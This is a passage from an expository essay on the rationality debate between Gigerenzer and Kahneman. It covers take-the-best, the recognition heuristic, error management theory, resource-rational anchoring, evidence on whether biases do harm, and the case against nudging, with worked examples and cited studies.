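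The best known is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some scale. Someone who wants to know which of two German cities is larger would:

1. Go through the available cues, starting with the most valid. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right city when it distinguishes between the two.
2. Stop at the first cue that only one of the cities has.
3. Choose that city and ignore everything else.

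In the original set of German cities, having a football team in the top division had a validity of 87 percent. Leverkusen has such a team and Münster doesn't. If no better cue separates them, take-the-best picks Leverkusen, even if the person also knows that Münster has a large university. That choice is wrong in this case, since Münster has about twice as many people.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report tests of such rules on 20 real data sets, with subjects ranging from city populations to school dropout rates. The tests mainly compared the rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue and sums the results.

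| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on the data used to set it up | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Using cues in random order, stopping at the first that decides | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the old data best but lost nine points of accuracy on new data, while take-the-best lost four. Most researchers had assumed that heuristics save effort but lose some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton report in *Homo Heuristicus* that experienced decision theorists guessed take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

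Some managers use a similar rule, treating a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. *Taking Heuristics Seriously* (Gigerenzer, 2016) reports that this rule classified 77 percent of an airline's customers correctly, compared with 74 percent for a complex statistical model. The rule was also more accurate at a clothing retailer, at 83 percent against 75, and a six-month version was as accurate as the model at an online CD shop.

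#### Why ignoring information can help

A method that learns from a sample also fits the sample's random variation. Ignoring a cue adds bias but avoids the variance that comes from estimating the cue's importance, and in a small sample that variance can be the larger part of the error.

Suppose half the houses in a town have a garden, which adds $4,000 to the price, and prices otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $10,000. An estate agent who ignores gardens will value houses with one $2,000 too low on average and the rest $2,000 too high. With prices in thousands of dollars, this adds 2² = 4 to the mean squared error. A second agent estimates the value of a garden from n past sales, half of them of houses with gardens, by taking the difference between the two average prices. That difference has a variance of 400/n. The agent adds half the difference to the overall average for a house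 with a garden and subtracts half for a house without, so error in the estimate adds a quarter of that variance, or 100/n, to the mean squared error.

With 16 past sales, the second agent's extra error is 6.25, which is larger than the 4 from ignoring gardens. With 25 sales the two agents' extra errors are equal, and with 100 sales the second agent's is only 1.

Investment is an extreme case of this. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with the rule of dividing money equally among the options, and none was consistently better. They calculated that with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split.

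But the case for simplicity has limits. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and regression can be treated as the two ends of a range of methods, and that methods in between did better in all their simulations. In the estate agent example, with 25 past sales, an agent who adjusts by only half the estimated value of a garden has a bias of 1, which adds 1 to the error. Halving the adjustment also cuts the variance to a quarter, or 1. The total error of 2 is half that of either of the first two agents. So anyone able to do the calculation can do better by giving weak evidence a small weight than by ignoring it.

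How well the heuristics did also depended on the methods they were compared with. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, points out that regression had 18 variables and data from fewer than 30 schools in the contest on dropout rates, so its failure was no surprise. Gigerenzer and his colleagues later compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including neural networks and decision trees, and it predicted city populations better than those too. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment in which it did worse than a version that took account of overlaps between cues.

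Researchers now understand fairly well when one-reason rules succeed. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to only 7, so they can never outweigh the first. Take-the-best then makes the same choices as a method that weighs all four. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, describe this and two other favourable conditions, and cite a study of 51 real data sets that found these conditions to be very common. In the median data set, a one-reason rule did as well as a linear one in about 90 percent of cases.

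#### The recognition heuristic

A person who recognises only one of two cities can guess that the city they recognise is larger. This recognition heuristic works because people hear more about large cities than small ones, and it can give an advantage to someone who knows less.

In a hypothetical quiz, players see pairs of cities drawn from a list of 100 and pick the larger one. When players have heard of only one city in a pair, they pick it and are right 80 percent of the time. When they have heard of both, they use what else they know and are right 60 percent of the time. When they have heard of neither, they guess and are right half the time. A player who has heard of all 100 cities therefore scores 60 percent. For a player who has heard of 50, about half the pairs contain one known city, a quarter contain two and a quarter contain none, so the expected score is (0.5 × 80) + (0.25 × 60)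 + (0.25 × 50), or about 68 percent. The player who has heard of fewer cities does better only because recognition is a better guide than further knowledge in this example.

#### Whether people use these rules

A rule that predicts well in computer simulations may not be the rule people use. Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks (2003) gave people a task suited to take-the-best and recorded which cues they looked up. Most people searched economically, but only a third followed all three steps of the rule, and many kept looking after finding a deciding cue. Arndt Bröder (2000) found that more people used the rule when they had to pay for information.

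Results for the recognition heuristic depend on the test. Todd and Gigerenzer report that more than 90 percent of participants acted in accordance with it. But someone who picks Munich over a town they've never heard of may be relying on recognition or on knowing that Munich is big. Daniel Oppenheimer (2003) separated these two explanations by pairing invented foreign cities with nearby places that his participants knew to be small. Participants chose the invented city more often than not.

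Benjamin Hilbig and Tobias Richter also argued that people use knowledge beyond recognition. Brighton and Gigerenzer replied in *Towards competitive instead of biased testing of heuristics* that Hilbig and Richter had neither specified nor tested a rival model of how people combine that knowledge. It is fair to ask for such a model, but even without one, Oppenheimer's result counts against the claim that people rely on recognition alone.

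Kahneman said little in public about these rules after the 1990s. In *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, Collins found only one substantive comment on Gigerenzer's approach in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, an endnote where Kahneman called the evidence that people use such heuristics thin and contested. Kahneman also doubted that the mind needs frugal rules, since the brain handles large amounts of information in parallel.

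These successes also involve different heuristics from the ones blamed for the biases on the usual lists. The accuracy of take-the-best does not show that judging by resemblance is accurate, or that people should let a wheel of fortune influence an estimate. Anyone who wants to defend the heuristics of 1974 as accurate has to test them directly. Hertwig and his colleagues did this for availability in the causes-of-death study, where the cases people recalled were mostly a good guide to the true numbers.

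### When one mistake costs more than the other

Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000, and Haselton and Nettle extended it in 2006. If one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, the best policy is to make the less harmful one more often, even if that means more mistakes in total.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle that has a probability p of being a predator. Fleeing from nothing costs F, the price of a false alarm. Failing to flee from a predator costs M, the price of a miss. Staying costs p × M on average, and fleeing costs (1 − p) × F. The animal should flee when

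p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (M + F) > F, so the threshold is

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm wastes 5 units of energy and a miss does harm equivalent to losing 95. The animal should then flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 5 ÷ (5 + 95), or 5 percent. If a rustle has a 10 percent chance of being a predator, the average loss is 9.5 units from staying and 4.5 from fleeing, so fleeing is better even though nine out of ten such alarms will be false.

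Haselton and Buss applied this reasoning to courtship. They argued that for ancestral men, missing a willing partner was a worse mistake than pursuing an unwilling one, so men should overestimate women's sexual interest. For women, trusting an uncommitted man was the worse mistake, so they should underestimate men's commitment. Their surveys found both patterns, but they used women's judgments as the standard for measuring men's accuracy. Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban (2015) found that women's estimates of other women's interest were close to men's, so part of the gap may come from women understating their own interest.

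#### Biased action and biased belief

Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson (2010) pointed out that the threshold formula justifies an action, not a belief. An animal can know that the chance of a predator is 10 percent and still flee. It has then made no error, and error management becomes ordinary decision theory. Haselton and Nettle define a cognitive bias as a distorted representation, so they need to explain why the animal would get the probability wrong.

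A second animal might flee only if it thinks a predator is more likely than not, but overestimate the odds by a factor of 19. It would take a true chance of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, to be even odds, so it would have the same threshold as the first animal. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them in this environment.

The two animals behave differently when the losses change. Suppose both are next to a burrow, so that a miss loses them only 5 units. The threshold rises to 50 percent, and the first animal ignores a rustle with a 10 percent chance of danger. The second treats the odds of danger as 19 to 9 instead of 1 to 9, so it flees. Fleeing loses it 4.5 units on average, whereas staying would have lost it 0.5. An animal that exaggerated the danger and also allowed for the losses would do worse still in the open, because it would count the loss from a miss twice.

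James Marshall and colleagues made a similar objection in 2013 to a model in which overconfident individuals win more contests over food or territory. They argued that an individual with accurate beliefs could do at least as well by weighing the value of the prize against what it could lose by fighting. They also noted that researchers infer biased beliefs from biased behaviour, though the behaviour may have another cause.

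McKay and Efferson thought the theory added something new if minds can't both hold accurate probabilities and adjust their thresholds whenever the consequences of errors change. A fixed exaggeration might then be the best available design. But showing this requires evidence about the limits of a particular mind as well as the consequences of its errors.

A false belief can also benefit the person who holds it by influencing other people. In experiments by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019), people who expected to be paid for convincing others that they had done well on a test became more overconfident about their results. When the experimenters raised people's confidence with random feedback, those people were also more persuasive face to face. The benefit comes from the false belief itself, because accurate beliefs would have made them less convincing. They gain by misleading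 their listeners, so the bias can be useful to each person and harmful to the group.

### Stopping when more thought isn't worth it

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a way of thinking resource-rational if it strikes the best balance between good results and the effort of thinking. Unlike Gigerenzer, they accept that people often give up accuracy to save effort, and they ask whether people make that trade well.

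Their main example is anchoring. In the model they published with Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman in 2018, people start from the anchor and improve their estimate in small steps. Each step takes about the same time, but the improvement is large at first and then shrinks.

Suppose an anchor is 40 points away from the answer a person would reach with unlimited thought, and each second of adjustment halves the remaining distance. The first four seconds remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If each point of error costs one cent and each second costs three, the fourth second costs more than it saves, so the person should stop after three seconds, still 5 points too close to the anchor. If each second costs six cents instead, the person should stop after two seconds, 10 points short. If each second costs three cents but each point of error costs two, the person should stop after four seconds, 2.5 points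 short.

In two experiments, Lieder and his colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. As the model predicts, people adjusted less from the anchor when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. This happened whether they came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters supplied it.

Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of much larger incentives. They tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for anchoring, base-rate neglect and two other kinds of error, and offered some of them more than a month's income for good answers. The high stakes increased the time people spent by about 40 percent but improved their answers only slightly or not at all. People were evidently willing to think harder, so they can't have made the errors just to save effort. To explain the errors as resource-rational, we also have to assume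 that more thought of the same kind would not have helped, because people didn't know a better method.

That addition illustrates a common worry about the theory. A researcher free to choose the costs, the goal and the available mental operations can make almost any error look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising the assumed limits when a model's predictions fail, which is normal scientific practice but also makes the theory hard to refute. The anchoring experiments are good evidence because the researchers set the costs themselves, and the results could have contradicted the theory.

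The model also leaves part of the wheel-of-fortune result unexplained. It describes how far people should move from a starting point, but people who know a number is random have little reason to start from it. They may do so because numbers that others mention are usually informative. Anchoring would then be a sensible habit in conversation that led people to make a mistake in that experiment.

### Whether evolution selected the biases

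Imagining how a bias might have helped doesn't show that evolution selected it. The bias could be a by-product of something useful, as the colour of blood is a by-product of how it carries oxygen. Selection also worked in past environments. A strong taste for sugar probably helped people when food was scarce, but it now contributes to tooth decay.

The evidence of adaptiveness is better for some perceptual biases than for most of the listed cognitive biases. John Neuhoff found that listeners hear an approaching sound as closer than a receding sound at the same distance, which gives them more time to get out of the way. Rhesus monkeys also pay more attention to sounds that grow louder than to sounds that fade. In 2012, Neuhoff and his colleagues reported that weaker or less fit people left themselves a larger margin of safety. An evolutionary account predicts this, since slower people need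 more warning, whereas a simple flaw in hearing would not obviously depend on fitness.

Few explanations of the 1974 biases make such specific predictions. For instance, nobody has shown that people who neglected sample size had more surviving children, and it is hard to see how anyone could show this.

### Whether biases do harm

If biases were mostly useful or harmless, people who show them should do no worse in life than those who don't. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that people are harmed by incoherence, meaning judgments or choices that contradict each other. They distinguish coherence from accuracy. Someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 percent sure that it does, is coherent but wrong. South Africa's government acted on a similar belief and delayed providing treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

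The classic argument that incoherence costs people money is the money pump. A woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the item she started with and less money. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on the subject but no example of anyone being continually exploited in this way.

They also searched for costs of preference reversals. Many people would rather play a bet with a good chance of a small prize (A) than one with a poor chance of a large prize (B), but put a higher price on B. Suppose a man with $2 values A at $3 and B at $5. He buys B for $5, which leaves him $3 in debt. He swaps it for A, which he prefers, then sells A for $3. He now has no bet and no money, so the three trades have cost him $2.

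The search for such reversals returned 1,036 articles, but only four had tested whether the reversals left people worse off. In one, experimenters exploited people's reversals as in the example, and the rate fell from 33 percent to below 5 percent after nine rounds. In another, a group's reversals dropped from 55 to 1 after three transactions. Searches on framing and on the effect of adding an irrelevant option found almost no studies of whether these effects left people worse off. Arkes and colleagues then asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved further attention.

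They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Most of the studies hadn't measured costs. In the four that had, the reversals lost people money until they learned better. They learned quickly because someone took their money immediately and repeatedly. A person who chooses a pension or an operation gets one try and may never find out how the alternative would have turned out.

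Later summaries make the search sound more conclusive than it was. Gigerenzer (2018) wrote that trading or financial feedback made preference reversals largely disappear in more than 1,000 studies that had identified them. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) mentions a search of more than a thousand articles on several biases "with the same result", but doesn't say how few of them had measured costs.

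Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tried to measure the value of coherence directly by asking 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether the academics' probabilities fitted Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. Coherence and accuracy had zero correlation. But the men's beliefs about the test's pros and cons didn't explain whether they had taken it, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when people do act on incoherent beliefs.

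#### Bias scores and life outcomes

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that contradictions do harm, so their work wasn't designed to find harm from overconfidence or from misjudging facts. Researchers have found some evidence of such harm in other studies.

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff (2007) tested 360 adults on framing, overconfidence, sunk costs and other decision skills. They also asked whether the participants had experienced bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, from missing a flight to going bankrupt. People with better test scores reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was 0.29, so the scores accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes, which is modest but not negligible. Some relationship remained after the researchers allowed for intelligence and social background. However, the outcomes were self-reported,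 and some of the tests measured the ability to follow rules rather than bias.

Marie Juanchich and colleagues (2016) used the short test that includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. People who did well on it also reported better outcomes, but their scores did not improve on predictions made from personality and decision-making style.

Financial outcomes can be measured more objectively. Most people underestimate compound growth. At 7 percent a year, savings grow to 7.6 times their original value in 30 years, but someone who overlooks the interest earned on earlier interest expects only 3.1 times. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found that American households in which this bias was stronger borrowed more and saved less. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a discount broker. Those that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, while the market returned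 17.9 percent. Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence, but they measured trading and not confidence, and some people may have traded for fun.

This evidence is enough to reject the general claim that biases have no link with people's wealth or well-being, though it doesn't prove that a particular bias caused a particular loss. Contradictory preferences may still be mostly harmless, because few people ever meet a trader who exploits them.

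### The "bias bias" and the case against nudging

Gigerenzer uses the term "bias bias" for a tendency to see systematic biases "even when there is only unsystematic error or no verifiable error at all". In an earlier version, he described it as diagnosing biases in others without seriously examining whether there is a problem. Managers who rely on the nine-month rule ignore most of what they know about their customers. He jokes that researchers could call this the "hiatus fallacy" and add it to Wikipedia's list as the 176th entry.

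His target is an argument for nudges, changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. A common example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. As Gigerenzer reconstructs it, the argument has three premises:

1. People's intuitions are systematically biased.
2. Education can hardly correct these biases.
3. The biases cost people wealth, health or happiness.

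Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, accepts that nudges are nothing new but objects to justifying them by a hidden irrationality in people's minds. The conclusion of the argument he objects to is that governments should nudge people towards better behaviour. He thinks the bias bias undermines its first premise, the success of training in statistics its second, and the search by Arkes and colleagues its third.

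Gigerenzer also suggests that claims about people's biases have served commercial interests. After a jury awarded $5.3 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon quietly funded research that cast doubt on jurors' abilities and used it in its appeal. The funding is a good reason to examine such research carefully, but it doesn't show that the jurors reasoned well.

He defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy, but he has not measured one in researchers. He has collected cases in which they found too much bias, much as they collected cases in which other people reasoned badly. In 2024, he noted that the 1974 article had over 15,000 citations by 2020, compared with 479 for the 1967 review that praised people's statistical intuitions. He called this citation bias "a form of confirmation bias". But the 1974 article also offered a new theory that other fields could use, which would have earned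 it more citations in any case.

The argument also doesn't cover every reason for nudging. An employer has to choose a pension plan default, whether or not employees are biased. An essay reprinted in the Columbia Gorge News argues that nudges such as a well-placed salad bar work because they go along with people's shortcuts. On that view, someone could accept ecological rationality and still support nudges.

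How well nudges work is a separate question. They do seem to work on average, but much less than published trials suggest. Gigerenzer cites a meta-analysis of 212 studies that found a small to medium effect, and a reanalysis that found no benefit after correcting for unpublished studies. He adds that countries where everyone is an organ donor by default have more registered donors than other countries, but no higher rates of actual donation. But Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) had access to all the trials run by two American nudge units, including the unpublished ones. In 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

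Gigerenzer would rather teach people to understand risks and use good heuristics, an approach known as boosting. The debate continues in policy journals. In *A reply to Luc Bovens*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) respond to the philosopher's comments on their proposal to move from nudging to boosting. The two approaches can be combined, using defaults to help people who will never take a course and teaching people to handle situations where nobody has set a good default.

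### Where the two sides still disagree

Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that heuristics are usually effective, so showing that some heuristics work well does not refute their view. Gigerenzer repeats the psychologist Lola Lopes's complaint that they did not give a single example of a heuristic working well. The complaint is a little harsh, given their remarks about distance and recall, but their followers did mostly count failures.

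In his 2024 account, Gigerenzer argues that the two sides disagree about what counts as rational, not merely about how rational people are. He argues that probability theory is the right standard only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where people know every possible outcome and its consequences, as in roulette. In a large world, such as a war or the launch of a new product, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, and a simple rule may be the best anyone can do.

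This distinction is useful, but most of the errors in the 1974 article remain errors under it. The problems about hospital births, the urn and the seven draws from a bag of marbles are all set in small worlds, and people still got them wrong. Gigerenzer could reply that people applied habits from large worlds. That would explain the errors without making the answers correct, and Tversky and Kahneman could have agreed with it.

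The distinction matters more for decisions such as whom to marry or which business to start. A psychologist who criticizes someone for ignoring information in these decisions has to show that using it would have led to better results. The contests between take-the-best and regression were attempts to test this kind of claim. Critics of heuristics have often skipped this step, and so have defenders who call a habit adaptive without checking how well it works.

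Other writers also think the dispute is about more than error rates. In *Rationality wars*, Hortal (2025) traces it through economics, psychology, public policy and philosophy, and treats it as a dispute about the nature and scope of rationality. The tone has softened since Kahneman's death in 2024. In a 2025 article, quoted in the blog post *Danny Kahneman remembered by Gerd Gigerenzer* (2026), Gigerenzer says that Kahneman's most important legacy may be his willingness to design studies with his opponents, as he did with Hertwig on the Linda problem.
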